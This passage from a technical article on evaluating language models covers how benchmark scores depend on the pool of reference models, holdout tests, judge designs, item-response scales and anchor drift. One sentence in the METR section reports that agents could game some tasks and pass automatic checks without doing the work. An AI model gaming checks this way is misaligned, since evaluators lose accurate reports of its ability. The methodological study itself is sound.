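Model-made labels also lack a safeguard of human-judged pools, where an unjudged document can only lower a new system's score. Buckley and colleagues therefore consider it safe to claim that a new method beats published TREC results, even on a biased collection. The risk is that a good new method appears to bring no improvement, or that two systems from outside the pool are ranked in the wrong order. A language model's labels can err in either direction, and they can raise the score of a new system that resembles the labeler. A win under such labels may then reflect the resemblance, and ruling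 that out requires human judgments of the documents on which the compared systems differ.

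## How to test whether a result depends on the pool

The idea behind Zobel's test for search collections works for any tool built from models. A researcher removes part of the reference pool, rebuilds the tool and scores the same targets again:

1. Build the tool from the full pool R, score every target, and save the targets' answers.
2. Remove one model, one family, or every model released after a chosen date. Repeat every step that used the removed models, including the choice of items, the difficulty estimates and the weights of any judges.
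3. Score all the targets, including the removed models, with the rebuilt tool. Reuse the saved answers, because new ones would add random variation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, removing the same number of models at random.
5. Compare both tools' scores with an independent result, one that no model in the pool helped to produce, such as marks from human experts.

If the tool's scale has an arbitrary zero, the two scales need linking before step 5. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) left out each of nine calibration models in turn and found median changes in item difficulty between 0.029 and 0.223 logits, the ability units of the one-parameter IRT model. The largest median change came from removing a Qwen 3 model with an unusually low ability of −1.27. If the nine abilities averaged zero, removing that model would raise the average of the other eight by 0.16.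 Most of the change could then be a shift in the zero point, which linking removes.

### What each split can detect

Leaving one model out of the pool, as in OpenTWBench's held-out scores, tests whether a result depends on that model being in the pool. It is a weak test of whether the result depends on related models, because those stay in the pool.

Leaving out a whole family tests for both, but only if the researcher knows which models are related. A model's origin is often unclear from its public name, and a model trained on another developer's outputs can be most closely related to a model outside its own family.

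A date split means building the tool from older models and using it to score newer ones, which is how people use most tools. It is the best test of extrapolation, but newer models may differ from older ones in strength, training method and the benchmarks they were tested on, all at once. If the tool fails, a separate split by strength can help explain why. Bowyer and colleagues' regression did well on an unfamiliar family but badly on stronger models, so a family holdout alone would have missed the problem. A date split also covers only changes that have already happened, and the next new kind of model may differ more.

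Random splits are the weakest test because the omitted models come from the same mixture as the pool. If a target model has four relatives and the pool is a random half of the other models, the chance that the pool excludes all four is only about 1 in 16. *ModelLens* (2026), a system that recommends models for a task, holds out entire families because a random holdout tests only models from the same population. In Paquin and Jain's audit of MMLU, item difficulties agreed almost perfectly between random halves but noticeably less between model generations. Random removals are still a useful control because they show how much scores change when the pool merely shrinks.

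### What to report

The table uses invented scores for eight models. Models A and E belong to one family, and the rebuilt tool leaves that family out of its pool. The independent result is on the same scale.

| Model | Full pool | Without A and E | Change | Independent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 80 | −4 | 79 |
| B | 82 | 82 | 0 | 81 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 0 | 74 |
| D | 69 | 70 | +1 | 70 |
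| E | 62 | 58 | −4 | 58 |
| F | 55 | 55 | 0 | 54 |
| G | 47 | 46 | −1 | 46 |
| H | 40 | 40 | 0 | 41 |

The two tools' rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, and 27 of the 28 pairs of models keep their order. The one reversed pair is A and B, so the top-ranked model changes.

Changes in score, rank and the order of close pairs can show whether a result depends on the pool. The change in score, Δ(m), is −4 for A and E and at most one point in either direction for the others. A falls from first place to second. The rate of reversals among close pairs counts only pairs whose original scores differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of 3 points, A and B are the only close pair, so the rate is one in one, compared with one in 28 across all pairs.

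The fourth quantity is the bias for the omitted models, which is their average score from the tool minus their average independent result. For A and E, it is +4.5 points with the full pool and +0.5 with the rebuilt tool. For the other six models, it is +0.3 with both. The change in score alone could mean that A and E scored too high with the full pool or that they score too low with the rebuilt tool. The independent result supports the first explanation here.

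The test should also report separately how well the scores predict results among the omitted models. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) tests scores that predict how well models will align or merge. For merging, it left out candidates that shared a base network, one group at a time, and recomputed the scores. The correlation between predicted and actual results was between 0.67 and 0.71 for the remaining candidates, but its median was 0.28 within the omitted groups. Part of this gap is expected, because candidates that share a base network probably differ less from each other, and a narrower range lowers the correlation.

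### Date splits and family holdouts on public leaderboards

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) ran both kinds of test on a tool that predicts a model's scores on many benchmarks from its scores on five. The pool determines which five benchmarks the tool uses and how it weights them. Smola measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the pool's average. As a control for each date split, Smola drew 50 random splits with the same numbers of models.

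| Source of scores | Older models | Newer models | R², date split | R², random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.694 |
| MTEB, a benchmark of text embeddings | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.784 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, cutoff January 2025 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.698 |
| Epoch AI, cutoff January 2025 | 119 | 158 | 0.635 | 0.409 |

In three of the four rows, R² is higher for newer models than for randomly chosen ones. This doesn't mean newer models are easier to predict, because R² compares the tool's errors with those from predicting the older models' average. Suppose older models average 50 on a benchmark, three newer ones score 70, 75 and 80, and the tool predicts 75 for all three. R² is then 0.97, although the predictions don't distinguish between the three models. It would be 0 if the baseline were the newer models' own average.

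With this correction, R² on HELM Lite fell to 0.371, which was 0.311 below the corrected control. On the Epoch AI data it fell to −0.963, so predicting the newer models' average for each of them would have been more accurate than using the tool. A researcher who reported only the uncorrected figures would have concluded that the tool worked well on new models.

The lower result on MTEB is also hard to interpret because it could reflect missing data as well as real change. The newer models had only 44% of the possible scores, compared with 72% in the random splits. Each date split also tests only one cutoff. On the Epoch AI data, the uncorrected R² ranged from 0.441 to 0.882 across four cutoff dates, which is a good reason to try several.

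Smola removed each large model family in turn and averaged the results. R² fell from 0.919 with random holdouts to 0.899 with family holdouts on MMLU, from 0.767 to 0.621 on MTEB, and from 0.719 to 0.382 on HELM Lite. It rose from 0.614 to 0.663 on a table that merges nine leaderboards. On MMLU and MTEB, the tool selected the same or nearly the same five benchmarks when the family was removed. The drops in R² on these two came from differences between the omitted models and the pool, not from a worse choice of benchmarks.

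R² differed widely between families, which the averages don't show. On MTEB, it was 0.868 for models developed by Minish Lab and 0.318 for those developed by Jina AI. The small loss on MMLU is probably an underestimate, because Smola identified families by model name, which left fine-tuned models with uninformative names in the pool.

### Held-out models in EvalBuilder

*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept three models hidden while AI agents built tests. Each agent had 16 hours to write roughly 50 tasks and a marking program, which together were meant to rank models in the same order as an expensive benchmark. The agent could query seven other models and see their benchmark results. The researchers then collected new answers from all ten models and checked how many pairs of models the short test ranked in the same order as the benchmark.

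Of the ten tests, the one that DeepSeek-V4-Pro built to imitate SWE-bench Verified failed most clearly. It correctly ordered 14 of 20 pairs of visible models, but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included a hidden model. On average, though, the ten tests correctly ordered 56% of the visible pairs and 51% of the pairs with a hidden model, and five of them did better on the pairs with a hidden model. Most of the tests were therefore poor even for the models their builders had seen. The 51% figure is also very uncertain, because there were only three hidden models and misplacing one can affect nine pairs.

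Claude Opus 4.7's imitation of SWE-bench Verified shows why the type of pair matters. It correctly ordered 15 of the 22 pairs that included a hidden model, but it gave all three hidden models the same score, so it could not rank them against each other. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the hidden models, so its results there are not independent of the test.

Six of the ten tests had an average error equal in size to their average absolute error. This can happen only if a test overestimates every model or underestimates every model. Such a bias would matter for any decision based on a fixed threshold, but pair counts can't detect it.

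### Crossed designs

When the pool consists of judges, rebuilding the tool means changing the judges. The comparison is clean only in a crossed design, where every judge scores every target on the same items. Suppose two judges would give these scores:

| Judge | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 6 |
| Q | 5 | 6 |

If P scored only A and Q scored only B, A would lead by 7 to 6. With the judges swapped, B would lead by 6 to 5. The full table gives both targets an average of 6 and separates two effects. P scores one point higher than Q on average, which doesn't affect the comparison when both judges score both targets. Pool dependence is the other effect, and it appears here as a 2-point difference between the judges in the gap between A and B. The earlier test for family preference, which compared judges on the same candidate, isolates this effect for related models.

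Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, extends this to many items and repeated runs. The error variance in comparisons between targets is

σ²(error) = σ²(target × item) / items + σ²(target × judge) / judges + σ²(target × item × judge) / (items × judges) + σ²(run) / (items × judges × runs)

Here σ²(target × judge) measures how much judges disagree about which targets are better, after allowing for their general strictness. More items shrink every term except that one. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from lasting differences between targets. With one judge and unlimited items, it levels off at

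σ²(target) / (σ²(target) + σ²(target × judge))

Anand estimated this ceiling from nine judges who scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each), running every judgment three times. On MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.600 with all nine judges and 0.798 with only the six current ones. The other three were a deliberately weak judge, an older model, and a duplicate of a panel member reached through another provider. A reliability figure therefore also depends on the pool of judges, and means little unless the researcher names them.

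It also depends on the targets, since a mixture of very weak and very strong models makes any test look reliable. The smallest difference that the design can detect avoids this problem because it doesn't use the variance between targets:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2 σ²(error))

For one judge and 30 MT-Bench items, this was 0.63 points on a 0-to-5 scale. It could also be used as the margin for close pairs.

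The method of judging can matter more than the number of judges. When four judges chose between each system's answer and a fixed baseline's, seeing each pair in both orders, the ceiling rose to 0.986, although this estimate used only 11 systems. Repeated runs also need to be checked for stored copies of earlier judgments. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated judgments were such copies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

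Judges can differ greatly in their average scores without making rankings unreliable. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in its MT-Bench scores, at the default setting, to such differences. If the differences are the same for every target, they cancel in a crossed design.

Prompts should also stay the same when the pool changes, because an audit that changes both could mistake an effect of the prompts for pool dependence. Li and Ni tested 15 models with 32 prompt configurations that varied in wording, option order and number of solved examples. With one configuration, at most 65% of the variation in measured item difficulty reflected stable differences between items. Averaging over all 32 raised that share to at least 91% in 24 or more of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark outside their main test.

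Adding more items can't correct the bias that arises when only some models receive a configuration. If a certain wording adds 2 points and only model A gets it, A gains 2 points on a test of any length. To measure this bias, Li and Ni compared each model with itself, computing one score from half of its wordings and option orders and a second score from the rest, so any winner was false. Averaging over the number of solved examples produced a false winner in 18.7% of comparisons, while requiring the same winner with and without solved examples produced one in 3.6%.

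Averaging also hid real reversals. In 16 pairs of models, the winner depended on whether the prompt contained solved examples, but the averaged comparison showed a single winner for 15 of those pairs. Averaging results across several rebuilds could hide reversals in the same way, so each rebuild's results should be reported separately.

### Errors that every rebuild shares

Rebuilding can reveal only errors that differ between pools. Suppose every available model accepts the same false claim in a medical answer. A target that repeats the claim gains a point and a target that corrects it loses one, no matter which judges the researcher removes. The error is the same in S(m; R) and S(m; R′), so it cancels in Δ(m), and the result appears perfectly stable.

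A crossed design also misses errors that all the judges share. If they all overrate the same target, the formula counts the error as a real difference between targets, which raises the reliability. The ceiling of 0.986 for pairwise choices therefore shows that the judges agreed about the systems, but not that they were right.

Finding such errors requires an independent result, such as expert marks on a random sample of answers or a laboratory measurement. A new panel of AI judges is a weak substitute because it may share the old panel's errors. Human marks contain errors too, so a second group of experts should mark some of the same answers. If the tool disagrees with the first group no more than the second group does, the disagreement is not evidence against the tool.

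## Designing measurement tools that stay valid for new models

Builders can use expert marks and other independent results in a measurement tool itself, as well as to find its errors afterwards, so that fewer parts of the tool come from AI models. Where that costs too much, the builder still decides which models to include, how to fix the scale, when to rebuild the tool and what to publish.

### Criteria from outside the pool

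An official answer key suits questions with short, definite answers, but it removes the need for an LLM judge only if a simple program can match responses to the key. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presents a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems from Meta. For 292 of them, an LLM judge compares the response with one correct answer, because a model may write 0.5 where the key has ½. A correct key still leaves the judge less room for error.

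Executable tests need no judge because a program runs the model's code and checks what it does. However, a model may pass the check without doing the task. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, revised its suite of mostly software tasks, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or agents could easily game the tasks. Automatic checks also miss some of what makes work useful. METR found that agents do substantially worse when it assesses their work as a whole.

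When no program can check a model's work, people can label it instead. In one task from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Expert time is expensive, so human labels often cover only a sample of the answers. The correction estimator described earlier can combine such a sample with cheaper predictions.

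People can also supply the difficulty scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled professionals take to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve for each AI agent m,

P(m completes a task) = 1 / (1 + e^−βₘ(log hₘ − log t))

where t is the human time, βₘ is the steepness of the curve, and hₘ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. No other AI model appears in the formula, so adding or removing models can't change hₘ.

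Human completion times don't depend on AI models, but they are expensive to measure for long tasks. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 suite that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. Human time is also an uneven guide to how hard tasks are for AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. These difficulty estimates come from a particular pool of AI models, so a different pool might show the flat stretch at different task lengths.

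### People are a reference pool too

Human completion times depend on who did the tasks. METR's professionals average about five years of relevant experience but know little about the particular project, and someone who already knew the code would be faster. If a new group took twice as long on every task, every model's time horizon would double, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same. If the new group were slower only on tasks longer than an hour, the gap between weak and strong models would grow, and progress would look faster.

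*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that if all the human times were off by as much as people typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's averages omit, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so trends are much more reliable than individual horizons. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time could also be wrong.

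People still have two advantages over models as a reference. The time they take on a task doesn't change when a developer releases a new model, and they don't share training data or ancestry with it. Both advantages weaken when people use AI. GIM's human comparison group could consult language models freely, so its results depend partly on which models were available. Patel and colleagues banned the use of language models in writing the problems, but their guidelines also required that at least two of three frontier models fail each problem, so the test was still adversarially filtered even though people wrote it.

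### Fixed item banks

In a fixed item bank, the builder estimates the items' difficulties and discriminations once and then keeps them constant. Patel and colleagues did this for GIM with 53 configurations, nearly all of them language models set to reason for a certain length of time. Five LLM judges scored the answers. The ability of a new model is then

θ = Σ aⱼ (yⱼₖ − γₖ + aⱼbⱼ) / Σ aⱼ², summed over all pairs of item j and judge k

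Here yⱼₖ is the score in log-odds, γₖ is the judge's general leniency, and aⱼ and bⱼ are the item's discrimination and difficulty. The formula contains no other target model, so a published score stays the same when new models join the leaderboard. Adding a new model also takes little judging, since using one judge instead of five changes abilities by about 0.13 logits on average and ranks by at most three places.

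Freezing the bank preserves the original pool's influence, because a, b and γ all come from that pool. Subtracting γ corrects for a judge that is lenient towards every model, but not for one that favors models from its own family. This is a risk here because three of the five judges are Google models.

Patel and colleagues tested the bank by removing each of 47 configurations in turn and re-estimating it from the rest. The omitted configuration's ability changed by at most 0.063 logits, close to the statistical uncertainty. This is little evidence about unfamiliar models, though, because the pool included 35 configurations of 11 models, and removing one of those left the same model in the pool with a different reasoning setting.

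The difficulty estimates for the bank's hardest items also depend on extrapolation. GIM's strongest AI configuration has an ability of about 1.6, while item difficulties reach 14.9. No model in the pool comes close to earning half marks on an item that hard, so its difficulty is estimated by extending a fitted line far beyond the data. The hard items leave plenty of room for better models, but the scale has not yet been tested in that range.

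A fixed scale can include new datasets. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak et al., 2026) calibrates a first dataset and chooses some of its items as anchors. For each dataset added later, it estimates the new items' parameters while holding the anchors' parameters constant, then chooses anchors from the new dataset too. Re-estimating all the item parameters together would shift the ability estimates of models that had already been scored.

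In tests on about 400 models, 100 anchors per dataset were enough to predict full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. On one collection of six datasets, the predicted and true rankings had a correlation of 0.94. Full re-estimation gave the same correlation, while a random sample of questions gave 0.91. Keeping the old parameters therefore reduced accuracy by almost nothing. But Habba and colleagues simulated adding new datasets, not new generations of models, which are harder for a frozen scale to handle.

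### When anchor items drift

Eventually the builder has to calibrate with newer models, and the old and new scales then need linking. Suppose three anchor items have these difficulties, and both scales use the same unit:

| Anchor item | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

The average change is −0.5 and the median change is −1, so an analyst converts a new score to the old scale by adding either 0.5 or 1. A new model with an ability of 0.5 on the new scale gets 1.0 on the old scale using the average and 1.5 using the median. If a developer requires extra safeguards for models with an ability of at least 1.2 on the old scale, this model needs them only if the analyst uses the median.

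The two links differ because item 3 has drifted. It became 1.5 units harder relative to the other two, perhaps because its official answer is out of date and newer models give the current one.

Psychometricians screen for drift by linking the scales, converting the new difficulties and comparing them with the old ones. With the average link, the converted difficulties are −1.5, −0.5 and 2, which differ from the old ones by −0.5, −0.5 and +1. If the limit were 0.3 units, all three items would fail, although the first two give the same shift. The analyst should therefore remove only the item with the largest difference from the link, then link again and repeat. Here, removing item 3 gives a shift of exactly 1 and leaves no difference between the old and converted difficulties of the other two items. Item 3 can stay in the test with its new difficulty, but it is no longer used to link the scales.

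This procedure assumes that most anchors are stable. If items 1 and 2 became easier because they leaked into training data, item 3 is the only stable anchor. The correct conversion then subtracts 0.5, which gives the new model an ability of 0 instead of 1.5. We can't tell from the difficulties alone which explanation is right. Private anchor items help because they are less likely to leak, so GIM keeps 205 of its problems private. Patel and colleagues also plan to review any model whose public and private scores differ by more than chance would explain.

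Analysts can also check whether answers fit the scale. Infit is the ratio of the actual scatter of answers around the IRT predictions to the expected scatter, so it should be near 1. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people's answers to rating-scale items with answers from language models playing different personas. For the language models, six of the seven items in each subscale had an infit below 0.70, which means the models' answers were more regular than predicted.

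Using more anchors makes the link more precise. If the changes in difficulty have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average shift is 0.29 with three anchors and 0.05 with 100. The anchors also need to cover the whole test. Habba and colleagues found that choosing the most discriminating items gave much larger errors than choosing items spread across difficulty and discrimination. No number of anchors can link two calibrations properly if whole types of item have changed in difficulty by different amounts, as recall and calculation did in the earlier example.

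### Linking through models and checking judges

Shared models can replace shared items as the anchors that link different groups of test items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) has the same models answer every item in a benchmark, which puts separately calibrated groups of items on one scale. This is easier with AI models than with people, who rarely have time to take every test. But developers retire models, which can make the anchors unavailable for later tests. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

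That update also shows how much results can shift when the tasks change but the criterion stays the same. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Costa examined seven models with horizons from both versions and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a constant shift can't convert horizons from one version to the other. Seven models are too few to estimate the slope well. Costa calculated that reliably detecting a slope of 1.1 would take about 31 models, if they were spread out and as noisy as these.

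LLM judges need anchors too, because a developer can update the model behind a judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled outputs. If its scores change, the judge must have changed, since the outputs and labels have not. This check can miss a bias towards a new model's style if none of the fixed outputs resembles that style.

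### Choosing and weighting the reference models

A good pool of reference models covers a wide range of ability, so that few items get the same result from every model. Running one model at several reasoning settings is an easy way to widen that range. In GIM, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.92 logits higher at its high setting than at its low one. But these configurations probably share many strengths and weaknesses, so they don't add much variety.

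The pool of reference models also has to be large enough. Habba and colleagues found that predictions on one collection of datasets were unstable with 25 reference models and needed about 100 to be reliable, but 25 were enough on MMLU. A builder can test whether a pool is large enough by repeating the calibration with smaller pools.

A pool with near-duplicate models needs either a limit on the number of models per family or equal weights for each family. Suppose a pool has eight models from one family, which pass an item 75% of the time, and one model from each of two other families, which pass it 25% of the time. The pass rate is 65% if models are weighted equally and 42% if families are weighted equally. If all ten models have the same overall ability, switching from equal model weights to equal family weights raises the item's estimated difficulty by almost one unit.

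Weighting families equally makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the weighted pool is only as informative as about 4.2 equally weighted models. Weighting by family also requires a clear line between families, which was already a problem for win rates.

A continuous measure of similarity avoids that sharp boundary. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use one to combine benchmarks. They turn each benchmark's description into an embedding and give less weight to benchmarks with many close neighbors. When a second benchmark joins a single isolated one, the total weight rises by

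(1 − k) / (1 + k)

where k is their similarity. An exact copy, with k = 1, adds nothing. An unrelated benchmark, with k = 0, adds a full unit, and one with k = 0.5 adds a third. The same rule could weight reference models, though Lin and Lin applied it only to benchmarks. It also brings a new model into the reference pool, namely the one that computes the embeddings.

Lin and Lin tested the method on 5,371 published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Adding copies of existing benchmarks moved models by an average of 0.63 places with the method's weighting, compared with 1.95 places with equal weights. The weighting made the ranking more stable but hardly more accurate. The ranking's correlation with rankings on omitted benchmarks was 0.802, compared with 0.799 with equal weights.

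Lin and Lin also equated the benchmarks, fitting a curve for each so that easy and hard ones share an ability scale. This makes it easier to keep old benchmarks that are too easy for top models but still separate weaker ones. Using the full set of benchmarks instead of a selection of ten raised the correlation from 0.765 to 0.802. A simpler linear method did slightly better on the full set, at 0.815, so the gain came from the added benchmarks rather than the kind of curve.

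Missing results can reverse the benefit of downweighting duplicates. If four copies of a benchmark each get a weight of 0.25, their total weight is the intended 1 for a model with results on all four, but only 0.25 for a model with a result on just one. Lin and Lin therefore calculate the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has results for. This removed the reversal in their tests with copied benchmarks.

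Developers of measurement tools should add strong models to the reference pool early, especially the first ones built in a new way. The failed predictions for early reasoning models showed the need for this. But a single early example isn't enough to establish what is typical of its kind.

### Recalibrating without losing the old scale

A fixed timetable for recalibration is simple but can miss a sudden change. It is better to recalibrate when a new kind of model arrives, when there is evidence that items have leaked, when the judge changes, or when the best models fail too few items. Patel and colleagues list leaked items and a revised set of judges among their reasons to update GIM. They tag each release with a version, so that users can say which item bank produced a score, and plan to rescore the whole leaderboard after an update.

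Rescoring keeps the current ranking consistent but changes published numbers, so builders should report old and new scores side by side for as many models as possible, as METR did in its January update. They should also separate the causes of any change. METR had replaced both its tasks and the software that runs them, so it tested five models on the old tasks with each version of the software. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. All the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, and METR attributed most of the overall change to the tasks and random variation.

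### When to withhold a score

A test says little about a model that passes nearly everything. In the one-parameter IRT model, the standard error of an ability estimate is

1 / √(Σ P(1 − P)), summed over the items

where P is the model's chance of passing each item. With 100 items of difficulty 0, the standard error is 0.2 for a model of ability 0, 0.47 for one of ability 3 and 1.23 for one of ability 5. If a model passes all 100, the best-fitting ability is infinite.

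According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The shape of the fitted curve also matters more for such models. In a sensitivity analysis, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

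A builder can report a lower bound instead of an exact score. A model that passes all 100 items in the example has an ability of at least 3.5, with 95% confidence. This shows that the model has crossed a danger threshold of 3, but not that it is below a threshold of 4. Showing that would require harder items.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* generates test items on demand. Its fixed items cover only the range of abilities in the reference pool. When a target model falls outside that range, a search generates new items near the level where the model starts to fail and adds them to the existing scale. The original pool can't be used to check this extended part of the scale, so the new items need recalibrating once other models reach that level.

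A score in the middle of the range can also be unreliable if the target's pattern of successes and failures is unlike any in the pool. Builders should use date splits like those in the previous section to set limits for both distance and misfit before they see the target's result. Otherwise they may be tempted to publish a surprising score for one developer's model and withhold a similar one for another's.

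### Publishing enough to rebuild the tool

The minimum disclosure is the exact version of each reference model, the date the pool closed, and any known relatives of the target among the reference models, judges and question writers. Rebuilding the tool with another pool requires data beyond this, and which data depends on the tool.

| Tool | Data needed to rebuild it |
|---|---|
| Win rates and ratings | Result of every comparison, with both competitors and the judge |
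| Item difficulties | Each model's result on each item |
| Filtered test | Rejected items as well as accepted ones, with the reference models' answers |
| LLM judge | Targets' full answers, judging prompt and individual verdicts |
| Map of models | Models' answers or probabilities, and the exact embedding network |

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for the routine release of item-level data, including the items, test conditions, answers and scores. To show this is feasible, the project behind the paper built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record stores the original question separately from the exact input the model received, so researchers can distinguish the effect of changing the pool of reference models from the effect of changing the prompt. Datasets cover between 11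 and 252 models each, so some probably have too few for reliable calibration.

The main objection to publishing the questions is that they can leak into training data. For item difficulties, a builder can avoid this by publishing the table of results with code numbers in place of the questions, but a different judge can't be tested without the answers. As a compromise, GIM releases 615 problems with their parameters and reports only aggregate results for the other 205. Patel and colleagues also withhold the results of six of the 53 configurations for confidentiality, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how much those six influenced the scale.

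Because METR released its data and analysis code, outsiders could discover the flat stretch in its difficulty scale and calculate the effect of failed human attempts. The released data wasn't enough to determine whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, so ErnestScribbler has had to ask METR for more.
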